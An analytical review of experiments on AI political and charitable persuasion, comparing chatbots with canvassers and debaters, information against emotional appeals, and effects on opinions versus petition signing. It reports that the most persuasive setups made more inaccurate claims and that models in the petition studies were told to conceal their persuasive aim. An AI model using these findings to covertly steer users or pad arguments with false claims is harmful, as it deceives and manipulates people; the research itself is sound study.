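The fourth experiment measured real donations. After a conversation, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

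The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The gap was 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is correct for these averages. But the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the gap.

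People who talked with the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to give money than people who talked with a canvasser, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

A donation is less likely than a survey answer to be just an attempt to please the researchers, because it takes money. But it is weaker evidence that people changed their minds, since few people object to helping children and the persuaders only had to get them to act. The money was also a small sum that participants had only just received. Persuading someone to switch parties or set up a monthly donation would be much harder.

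Experienced fundraisers ought to be good at emotional appeals too, but the AI's win doesn't show that it makes better ones, because its instructions were to talk about the results of giving.

### What "AI outperforms humans" can mean

The evidence indicates that **in text conversations with strangers, leading AI systems instructed to persuade through information change more opinions than ordinary people, elite debaters or professional canvassers do.** For single messages, the evidence shows only that AI matches people or has a small lead. It doesn't show that AI is better than people at political persuasion in general, which also includes speeches, friendships and television debates.

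Text is a big part of politics. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. But text also suits AI unusually well. In the first two expert experiments, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and began replying in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In a spoken conversation, the AI could talk no faster than the other person could listen, and a human could talk much faster than they type.

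Being seen and heard might also make human persuaders more effective, though perhaps not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which sympathetic listening did not make a video call more persuasive.

Relationships could matter more. The persuaders and participants had never met, but a lot of political persuasion happens between friends, relatives and colleagues. A stranger with 30 facts about rent control may be less persuasive than a sister who has just been evicted, but none of these experiments tested that.

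The participants had signed up for paid online studies. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, including groups based on age and politics, so it doesn't depend on one unusual type of participant. It also held in people's first sessions, before they had any practice at being persuaded. But the sample did not include people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes, and most of the effect on participants had faded when the researchers contacted them again months later.

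Finally, these studies tested only the people researchers managed to recruit. The canvassers were 19 people from one firm, and the consultants who faced GPT-4 were eight Democrats. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators might do better than their experts did. They would need to do a lot better to match the AI, since even the best debater was 4 points behind it after coaching.

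## Does AI persuade through emotion or through information?

The AI systems that beat the debaters had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, because that approach had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier *Levers* experiments. Most of the research suggests that information accounts for much of AI's effect on political opinions. It provides less evidence about emotion than it seems to, because the main experiments did not include a plain emotional appeal.

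### Eight ways to persuade

For the *Levers* study, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The study counts 76,977 participants, although only about 42,000 different people took part, some of them more than once. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random:

- **Information:** present lots of facts and evidence.
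- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the policy to the other person's own moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen to them before arguing.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- **Debate:** use a mixture of techniques found in British parliamentary debates.
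- **Mega:** choose freely from descriptions of all the strategies above.
- **Plain:** be as persuasive as possible, with no advice on how.

The information prompt shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points. That was 2.29 points more than the plain prompt, which gave the model no advice (confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The second-best prompt beat the plain prompt by only 1.37 points, so storytelling can't have added more than that. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt. Models were assigned prompts at random, so the prompts must have caused these differences.

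The failure of deep canvassing is surprising, since exchanging personal stories on the doorstep has changed attitudes for months. But a chatbot has no personal experiences, so any personal story it tells is borrowed or made up. The conversations also averaged only seven turns, so a model that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left to make its case. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the motivational interview, in which GPT-4 asked questions and offered no arguments, was also often the weakest treatment.

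Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence persuade more than these psychological strategies "at least as implemented by current AI", which leaves open whether a person or a better model could make the same strategies work.

### Counting claims

If information persuades people, conversations with more of it should be more persuasive. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.87).

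Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. The correlation between a prompt's claim density and its persuasive effect was 0.77, but the study compared only eight prompts, so the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the study, made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

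In a separate part of the study, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each possible reply would change the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open-source Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. It also increased the number of claims they made, even though the researchers had not told them what kind of argument to use.

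The increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation, though. If the rate of 0.30 points per claim applies here, that would explain about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain, and the rest must have come from something else about the chosen replies. They may have contained better claims, been written more clearly, or been more moving.

Across every combination of model, prompt and training in the study, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models with only the commercial developers' training, or that training plus reply selection, the figure was 75 percent. Those are large shares for a single, rather crude measure, but they leave substantial variation that other causes may explain.

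### More claims, fewer true ones

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o also checked the claims and rated 81 percent of them more accurate than not. But the most persuasive setups were usually among the least accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 82 to 72 percent in one experiment and from 70 to 56 percent in another.

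Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using the most persuasive combination of everything they had tested. An AI set up this way would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average setup made 5.6 claims, and 16 percent were inaccurate.

The study found no sign that the persuasion came from false claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, although this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the other conditions, false claims gave no extra benefit once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims look more like a by-product, since a model that has to keep producing claims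 for one side of an argument may run out of true ones.

### Slowing the AI down

Telling a model to supply facts may change a conversation in other ways, so it also helps to test what happens when the model can say less. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to a human pace, with replies that took about 92 seconds to arrive and averaged 55 words instead of the usual 294. Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average length matched the debaters'.

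These limits cut the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. With them in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The conversations lasted about as many turns as before, so early departures don't explain the drop.

The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. At the *Levers* rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the actual drop was 4.2. This suggests that each extra claim adds less than the one before. The researchers' analysis uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. On that scale, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (an *R²* of 0.89). The figure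 was about the same for the human groups alone and the AI groups alone.

An *R²* of 0.89 is very high for social science, but it describes 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual conversations. Any other variable that tracks the number of claims would fit those averages nearly as well, and length is the obvious candidate. When the researchers compared the two, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is somewhat reassuring.

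People's ratings of their conversation partner also suggest that the AI's advantage did not come mainly from warmth, because throttling the AI lowered ratings of warmth less than ratings of its arguments and information. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well people felt understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while the AI seemed 7.5 points more human.

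People also liked the throttled AI less and felt less understood by it, so some of the lost persuasion could be due to lost rapport. People who had been less persuaded may also have given lower ratings on everything. Neither possibility explains why the informational ratings fell nearly twice as far as the ratings for liking and feeling understood.

The coached debaters' results are harder to explain by counting claims. Coaching raised their claim density by 54 percent, but that was only about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The throttled AI made about 12 and did no better. Either the debaters chose their claims more wisely or some other advantage made up for having fewer. When the researchers adjusted for claim density using all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points ahead of the AI, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 3.0. When they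 left out the throttled AI, humans were 0.9 points behind. Neither difference was reliable.

So the number of claims seems to explain most of the gap between people and AI, but probably not everything that makes someone persuasive.

### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, as the teenagers do in Petty and Cacioppo's example of a cigarette advertisement that lists 20 reasons.

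What "persuading through information" means depends on which explanation is right. If it is either of the first two, people are weighing the evidence, and Westen is wrong about them. If it is the third, they are hardly thinking about the evidence and are taking a mental shortcut, though not an emotional one.

Participants weren't checking the claims very well. They were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false (*r* = 0.05), and their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. They may still have been thinking about the claims, because someone can consider a false statistic carefully and have no way to know it is false.

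Speed might also have helped the AI by leaving people less time to come up with objections. People may let most claims pass when they instantly receive 294 words containing half a dozen of them, but they can think of a reply to a 54-word message that takes a minute and a half to arrive. Throttling changed both speed and claim density, so its result fits either explanation equally well.

Theories of persuasion predict that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, 14 percent of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect. The AI's effect therefore doesn't seem to have faded faster than the humans', which counts against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is very imprecise.

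### Taking the facts away

If facts are essential to persuasion, a persuader who can't use them should do badly. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, and the researchers told some of the AIs to avoid facts and evidence.

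In Canada, an ordinary conversation with an AI that supported Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the AI was not allowed to use facts, the increase was 2.5 points. But the ban made no reliable difference to vote choice when the AI supported his opponent, Mark Carney, or when it supported either candidate in Poland.

The mixed results may be partly due to imprecise estimates. In Poland, for example, the AI that supported Rafał Trzaskowski raised his vote share by 9.5 points compared with the AI that supported his rival, but the confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.4. With that much uncertainty, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of removing facts. Overall, Lin and colleagues conclude that the models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than on sophisticated psychological techniques.

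Chen and colleagues reasonably object to this kind of test because telling a model not to use facts may make it worse at arguing in general. A chatbot that can't mention rents, wages or crime figures may give vague, repetitive replies when asked why Canada should change its government. People might find those replies unpersuasive even if facts were never what made the chatbot persuasive. The test also removes information without adding emotion, so it can show that facts help but not that they help more than emotional appeals would.

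Research on conspiracy theories has reached similar conclusions about facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no evidence that conversations became less effective when the AI sounded more human or when researchers presented it as an expert. This supports the view that people respond to the evidence itself and not to a special trust in machines. However, conspiracy theories are an unusually favorable case for facts, because whether a plane hit a building is a more purely factual question than whether to raise the minimum wage.

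Lin and colleagues also examined which strategies were associated with more persuasion when the AI could argue freely. According to a referee's summary in the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper, the successful conversations were polite, factual and tailored to the person. Negativity and attempts to provoke anger were not associated with more persuasion. The referee objected that this evidence was only correlational and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The no-facts condition in the final paper partly provides one, but nobody ran the equivalent test for anger.

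The experiment on the 2024 US election also compared conversations about policy with conversations about character. If Westen is right that voters care more about how they feel about a candidate than about the candidate's positions, the conversations about character should have been more persuasive. Nature Asia (2025), summarizing the paper's overall findings, reports that the conversations about policy were more persuasive. However, the two kinds of conversation did not differ reliably in their effect on how people said they would vote.

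### Where more information did not help

The strongest evidence against the idea that AI persuades simply by providing information comes from Chen and colleagues. They gave some of their chatbots the information prompt that had worked best in the *Levers* study and just told the others to persuade. Averaged over all the models, the information prompt had no clear advantage, and its effect varied from model to model.

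The table shows the increase in the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, in percentage points, averaged across issues.

| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
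| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance, especially in the first experiment. The losses for the GPT models are more convincing because they are larger and occurred twice. Telling GPT-5 to use more information took it from the most persuasive combination in the second experiment to nearly the least persuasive.

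To find out why, Chen and colleagues drew a list of strategies from the conversations themselves rather than from persuasion theory. They showed small batches of conversations to GPT-5 mini, asked it what might explain the differences in persuasiveness, and merged its suggestions into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated all 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy, and a research assistant checked 100 of them.

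Conversations that used more sources, evidence and numbers were no more persuasive. Each additional point in the rating for this was associated with a change of just 0.007 on the five-point opinion scale, and the confidence interval (−0.013 to 0.026) rules out all but a tiny association. The strongest predictor of persuasion was a "call to action" (0.379), such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative. GPT-5 made these suggestions unusually often with the plain prompt. Arguing against what the person had said was associated with less persuasion (−0.334), as was hedging (−0.117).

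These figures are hard to interpret because a chatbot reacts to the person it is talking to. It might reasonably suggest phoning a representative once someone has been persuaded, and keep rebutting someone who hasn't, so the person's opinion would be shaping the strategy. The same problem could hide a real benefit of evidence if chatbots cite more statistics when people resist. Chen and colleagues accept that the associations may not be causal.

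But the comparison between the two prompts doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, so its result needs another explanation. Their experiments covered only two issues, and American participants may differ from British ones. The models were also newer, and a model that writes more than 600 words per conversation without being told to supply facts may already supply about as many as people can use.

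If so, the information prompt may have displaced something useful. With the plain prompt, the chatbots cited less evidence and appealed more to morals and values. This mixture worked at least as well as concentrating on evidence, and much better for GPT-5. These results don't show that the moral appeals were responsible, but they do show that telling a chatbot to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive.

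### Conviction and moral language

Persuasive writing can also differ in how certain it sounds. In the quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet out-persuaded people who had money at stake. Part of the AI's advantage seemed to come from maximizers, words such as "completely" and "absolutely" that made it sound sure of itself.

That explanation does not work for the political conversations in the debater experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, fewer boosters, such as "really", and fewer hedges, such as "perhaps". Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's lead. A confident tone may matter more in a quiz than in an argument about politics, where people already have opinions.

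AI also seems to use a lot of moral language. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Carlos Carrasco-Farré, which found that language models use more complex grammar than people do and engage more deeply with moral language. Such language does more than state facts, since calling a low wage "unjust" or a policy "cruel" makes a moral judgment and may well stir feelings too. But a difference in how AI and people write does not show which part of the writing changed anyone's mind. In the *Levers* study, the prompt that asked for moral arguments was one of the least successful.

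### The missing emotional appeal

None of the eight *Levers* prompts told a model to make people afraid, angry or hopeful. The storytelling prompt came closest, but it asked for a compelling narrative, which may not stir much emotion. The claim counts confirm that the information prompt produced more information, but the study's main results include no similar check on whether the storytelling prompt produced more emotion. Storytelling's modest effect could mean that emotion didn't persuade people, or that the models didn't make them feel much.

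By default, models rely heavily on reasoned appeals. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users, based on questions from Reddit. Logical appeals appeared in 69 percent of the models' turns in ordinary conversation, compared with 23 percent of popular human comments on the same questions. When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the share rose to 77 percent. People used negative emotion more than the models did, and only people used threats.

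The models could change their style, since they offered much more encouragement and emotional support on mental health, but they didn't do so for politics. This limits what we can learn from watching chatbots argue. If Lin and colleagues' models behaved the same way, few of them will have made strong attempts to anger people, which may explain why the study found no link between anger and persuasion.

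In 71 percent of their conversations, the human persuaders in the debater experiments reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. This adds a little evidence that softer approaches have no great advantage in text, even when humans use them. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and many may have turned to stories because they were short of facts.

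AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a think-tank commentary, presents the 2025 findings as a challenge to decades of campaigning built on fear, anger and hope. The findings do challenge the view that facts don't persuade, but they can't show that those campaigns were wrong to use emotion, because the *Levers* study didn't instruct any chatbot to write a frightening message. Campaigns also use emotional messages to get their supporters to donate or vote, which is a different goal from changing opinions.

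The experiments show that AI can change minds, and do it better than skilled people, with instructions that never mention emotion. AI's success therefore can't be taken as support for Westen's theory. Emotion may still contribute to that success, because claim density measures only the information in a message. The two versions of the minimum-wage argument, one with the dread of rent day and one without, contain nearly the same figures and would get nearly the same score. An AI that makes 37 claims about hungry children and closed hospitals may be informing people and upsetting them at once. To separate the effects of information and emotion, researchers would have to keep the claims fixed and vary only the feeling, much as Brader kept an advertisement's script and changed its music.

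## Do emotional appeals matter more when the aim is action?

Mobilization is aimed at people who already agree, so another statistic about rents may do little to get supporters of a $15 minimum wage to sign a petition for it. They may instead need a reason to act today, confidence that signing will help, or just someone to ask them.

Emotion could give people a reason to act today. Psychologists call anger an "approach" emotion because it pushes people to confront whatever is in their way, whereas fear can make them hold back. So emotional appeals might be the best way to get people to act, even though information changed the most opinions in the *Levers* study.

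### Anger and turnout

In *Election Night's Alright for Fighting* (2011), Nicholas Valentino and colleagues predicted that anger would mobilize people more than anxiety or enthusiasm would, and found support in an experiment and in national election surveys going back to 1980. In the experiment, people who had reflected on what made them angry about the 2004 campaign said they were more interested in activities such as donating money or wearing a campaign button. But they answered only minutes later, and people who express interest in donating while angry may never donate. The surveys can't show that anger caused anyone to vote, since strong disagreement with a party could explain both the anger and the vote.

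Official turnout records are better evidence. *Gloating Villains Can Raise Turnout by Triggering Voter Anger* describes two field experiments that Gregory Huber ran with civic groups. Five days before the November 2014 election in Mississippi, one group mailed 5,000 registered voters a letter that asked them to think of someone in politics they couldn't stand, and to imagine how happy that person would be if people like the reader stayed at home. Turnout was 26.9 percent among people who got no letter, and the letter raised it by 1.7 percentage points. In Florida special elections in 2019, the same message raised turnout by 1.3 points, from a base of 12.6 percent.

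These effects are far smaller than the 29-point rise in intended voting that Brader found, but they are effects on actual voting, days after people opened a single letter. Follow-up surveys suggest that anger contributed. Of the four letters tested in Mississippi, the one about the gloating enemy made people expect to feel angriest.

Anger had no clear advantage over other approaches. Another Mississippi letter, which described how happy a respected politician would be if people voted, raised turnout by an estimated 1.0 point, too close to the angry letter's 1.7 to tell which worked better. In Florida, a "report card" comparing each person's voting record with the average did just as well as the angry letter. The report card was factual, but it may also have embarrassed people into voting.

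An experiment in Zimbabwe was designed more carefully to keep the information constant. In 2015 the opposition party Transform Zimbabwe sent campaign messages to 929 supporters in 85 WhatsApp groups, randomly assigning each group an angry or an enthusiastic version. One pair of videos followed a grandmother taking a sick girl to a clinic. In the angry video, the clinic has no medicine, their truck breaks down in a pothole, and a man bribes a nurse to take their place at the hospital. In the enthusiastic video, set in a future Zimbabwe, the girl gets good care and goes home healthy.

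Over the next 24 hours, the groups that got the angry version scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on an index of supporter activity covering messages, participants, slogans and party symbols. This is good evidence that the choice of emotion matters when a party wants its supporters to speak up. However, posting in a chat group takes little effort, and a story about a bribed nurse arguably contains different information from a story about a good nurse. Both versions were also emotional, so the experiment can't show how well a plain list of facts would have worked.

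### Asking people to sign

Hackenburg and colleagues made the missing comparison in petition experiments that used AI as the persuader. They ran one study in September 2025 and another in March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total, some of whom took part in both. Each person talked with a leading model for about seven minutes, either about a petition or, in the control group, about a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions covered issues such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their details and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

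In the first study, talking with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. It also led participants to give the organization 8 pence more of their bonus. When asked to do a dull task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money, people who had talked with the AI made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and that difference was no longer reliable when the child-poverty petition was excluded. The AI may be much better at prompting easy actions than tedious ones, although it was instructed to get signatures, not clicks.

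Some models in this study were given an information prompt about the petition's subject, and others were given one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. The information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. On a 0–100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, those effects would be 5 points and about 2 points. But the information prompt had no advantage in getting people to sign the petition. It raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the random prompts.

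### Eight ways to get a signature

If information wasn't producing the signatures, something else must have been. For the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies drawn from research on how to get people to act:

- Emotional activation: arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid imagery, by asking the person to imagine being in someone else's position, and by presenting the problem as an injustice.
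- Anticipated regret: get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- Implementation intentions: help the person make a concrete plan for when, where and how to act.
- Identity labeling: encourage the person to see themselves as someone who acts on their values.
- Commitment escalation: move step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge.
- Issue information: give facts, evidence and expert findings about the subject.
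- Impact information: show what individual actions achieve in practice.
- Mega: choose freely from all of the above.

Unlike the *Levers* study, this one explicitly instructed a model to stir feelings. The researchers also checked whether the instructions worked by asking people afterwards how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was supposed to produce. The strategies broadly succeeded, so a weak result for emotional activation would be hard to attribute to the model failing to stir feelings.

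All eight strategies worked. Together they raised signing by 19.7 points, more than in the first study. Newer models or different petitions probably explain part of the increase, since the information prompt used in both studies also had a larger effect in the second.

The mega strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Issue information raised it the least, by 16.2. Emotional activation was one of the four strategies in between, which must have averaged about 19 points to produce the overall figure. Its lead over issue information was therefore at most 4.4 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a difference between two strategies is roughly 4 points either way, so even a 4.4-point lead would be barely distinguishable from chance.

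Emotional activation also did no better than helping people make a plan, one of the least emotional forms of persuasion. Anticipated regret, the other strategy that relied on feelings, was in the middle group too.

The models used different strategies, but all had the same basic instruction to persuade the person to sign without revealing that aim, which may help explain why their results were so similar. Spending seven minutes discussing a cause with a model trying to get their signature may account for most of the effect on participants, whatever the model says. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the hard part of getting people to act may be getting their attention, and these participants were paid to give it.

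The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, or from about half a point to 6 points on the same 0–100 scale, and some strategies had no reliable effect. Issue information had the largest effect or close to it. A campaign that picked its strategy by measuring opinions could therefore have chosen the one that produced the fewest signatures.

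### How separate are opinion and action?

In the 15-version experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05. The second study found a similarly low correlation, 0.18, across its eight strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about opinions may be a poor guide to behavior.

These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Each point is also an estimate with its own error, which tends to hide any relationship that exists. If the strategies barely differ in how many signatures they produce, any relationship would also be hard to detect.

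The comparisons between prompts are more convincing, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random and both studies found the same result. Information did well at changing opinions but had no advantage in getting people to sign. Similarly, the versions from which people reported learning more changed opinions more (*r* = 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second) but did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

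The most likely explanation is that the AI changed some people's opinions and led different people to sign. It changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. A check suggested that the scale's upper limit did not fully explain why supporters' opinions changed less. For example, facts about factory farming might persuade a skeptic that mother pigs suffer without persuading them to sign, while a long-standing supporter might learn little but sign because they finally have the chance.

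This is also a reason to be less alarmed by the 19.7 points. Getting supporters to sign a petition is ordinary campaigning, and it doesn't mean the AI made a fifth of the participants change sides. But elections often depend on which side's supporters turn out to vote, so an AI that only mobilized people could still affect the result.

### Letters from the future

A message can also move people emotionally without getting them to do more. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, had 1,654 American parents read about two versions of the year 2050, one where society had acted on climate change and one where it hadn't. Some parents read a formal, fact-based report. Others read the same content as a letter GPT-4 had written in the voice of a person living in 2050, or in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

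Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050 than the report did, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Neither letter increased support for a package of climate policies. The estimated effects were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about 0.2.

The result for action is less clear. Parents could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and the letters raised the share who did so by 3 and 4 percentage points. Neither increase was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals ran from a 2-point fall to a rise of 9 or 10 points. Across the whole sample, each extra point on the empathy scale went with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of donating. If empathy caused that difference, the letters should have raised donations by about 3 percentage points, close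 to the actual increases. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the extra empathy led to donations, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

The policy result is harder to explain away. Parents who felt more empathy supported climate policy much more, so the letters should have raised support by about 0.3 points, but they didn't. Powdthavee and colleagues found a possible reason in an unplanned analysis. Parents who read a letter rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Perhaps a vivid account of a better world made it sound like a fantasy. The letters also raised only empathy, with no reliable effect on fear, hope, guilt or motivation to act, which might have mattered too.

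The comparison is also flawed because it included only parents who had read about both futures. This left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, though the groups were meant to be equal in size. If less interested parents were more likely to give up on the letters, those who remained may have been unusually sympathetic, which would make the letters look more effective than they were.

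### Which feeling, and which action?

The letters relied mainly on empathy, and an angrier or more frightening message might have done better. Two large experiments on climate messages suggest that this depends on what people are asked to do. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Stirring up negative emotions did the most to increase the proportion of people who said they would share climate information on social media, raising it by 12.1 percentage points. But it appeared to reduce the amount of tedious work people did to have real trees planted.

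Fatigue may explain part of that reduction, since the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete. However, some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time. Outrage may prompt people to share content without motivating them to finish a task that takes more effort, such as eight pages of number puzzles.

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (2026), Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues compared 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans. The advocacy included writing to a member of Congress, and the researchers delivered the letters. The most consistently effective approach was to describe successful climate campaigns and tell people that taking part would make them happier and bring them closer to others. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage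 points. According to Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate*, approaches that relied on guilt and anger did less well on average.

That result counts against the idea that anger moves people to act, though most of these people had no connection to the cause and weren't party supporters with an enemy in mind. The winning message also doesn't show whether emotion or reason works better, because it combined a promise of good feelings with evidence that campaigning works. Claude used a similar kind of evidence when Hackenburg and colleagues had it compete with professional canvassers to raise money, and it won by explaining what a donation achieves.

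When researchers measure actions instead of opinions, information is no longer the most effective approach, but emotional appeals are not clearly the most effective either. Westen's advice might still suit a campaign whose supporters are staying at home, but the petition results suggest that helping them decide when and how to act would work at least as well.

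## Does fitting an emotional appeal to the individual add persuasive power?

Fitting a message to the individual has so far added little to AI's persuasive effect. But most experiments have fitted messages to people's age, politics, opinions or personality, not to the emotion most likely to move them.

Emotional targeting means choosing the emotion, or the way of arousing it, to suit the individual. A chatbot arguing for a $15 minimum wage might bring up executives' bonuses with a worker who is furious about low pay. It might tell a café owner who fears going out of business about similar cafés that survived a wage increase.

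Fitting an emotional appeal to the individual can only help if different people respond best to different appeals. Suppose half of an audience shifts 8 points after an angry appeal and 4 after a hopeful one, and the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same appeal shifts opinions by 6 points on average, while matching everyone correctly shifts them by 8. A system that guesses right 60 percent of the time shifts them by 6.4, which is only a fifth of the possible gain.

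*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that political messages usually sway different demographic groups in broadly similar ways. This suggests that targeting by demographics would bring only small gains, though people of the same age and party may still respond to different emotional appeals.

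### What a system would have to do

A system that targets emotions has to work out what a person feels or is prone to feel, choose an emotion to arouse, write an appeal that arouses it, and adjust when the person replies. Current models are much better at some of these steps than others.

Language models may be weakest at working out what is going on in someone's head. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. In one task, they had to persuade a bot that responded only to the right information, which they had to discover for themselves. Humans could do this, but o3 did no better than chance. With real people as targets, o3 succeeded 66 percent of the time and humans 45 percent. The model seems to have supplied plenty of information without working out what the other person was missing. The experiment concerned what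 people knew and wanted, not their moods, but it shows that a model can be more persuasive than humans without understanding its targets well.

Choosing the right emotion is hard even after reading a person well, because people can be wrong about whether feelings or beliefs underlie their opinions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues got the most signatures by letting the model pick its tactics during the conversation. But this approach beat the best single strategy by a margin small enough to be due to chance, so the result is weak evidence that models choose well.

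A system could also learn by trial and error. *MERIT* (2026) proposes a persuasive agent that talks with the same user over several years. The agent records the user's trust and receptiveness, how they negotiate, and which strategies have worked on them. This record could help it choose which emotion to appeal to, provided the user still responds to the same strategies.

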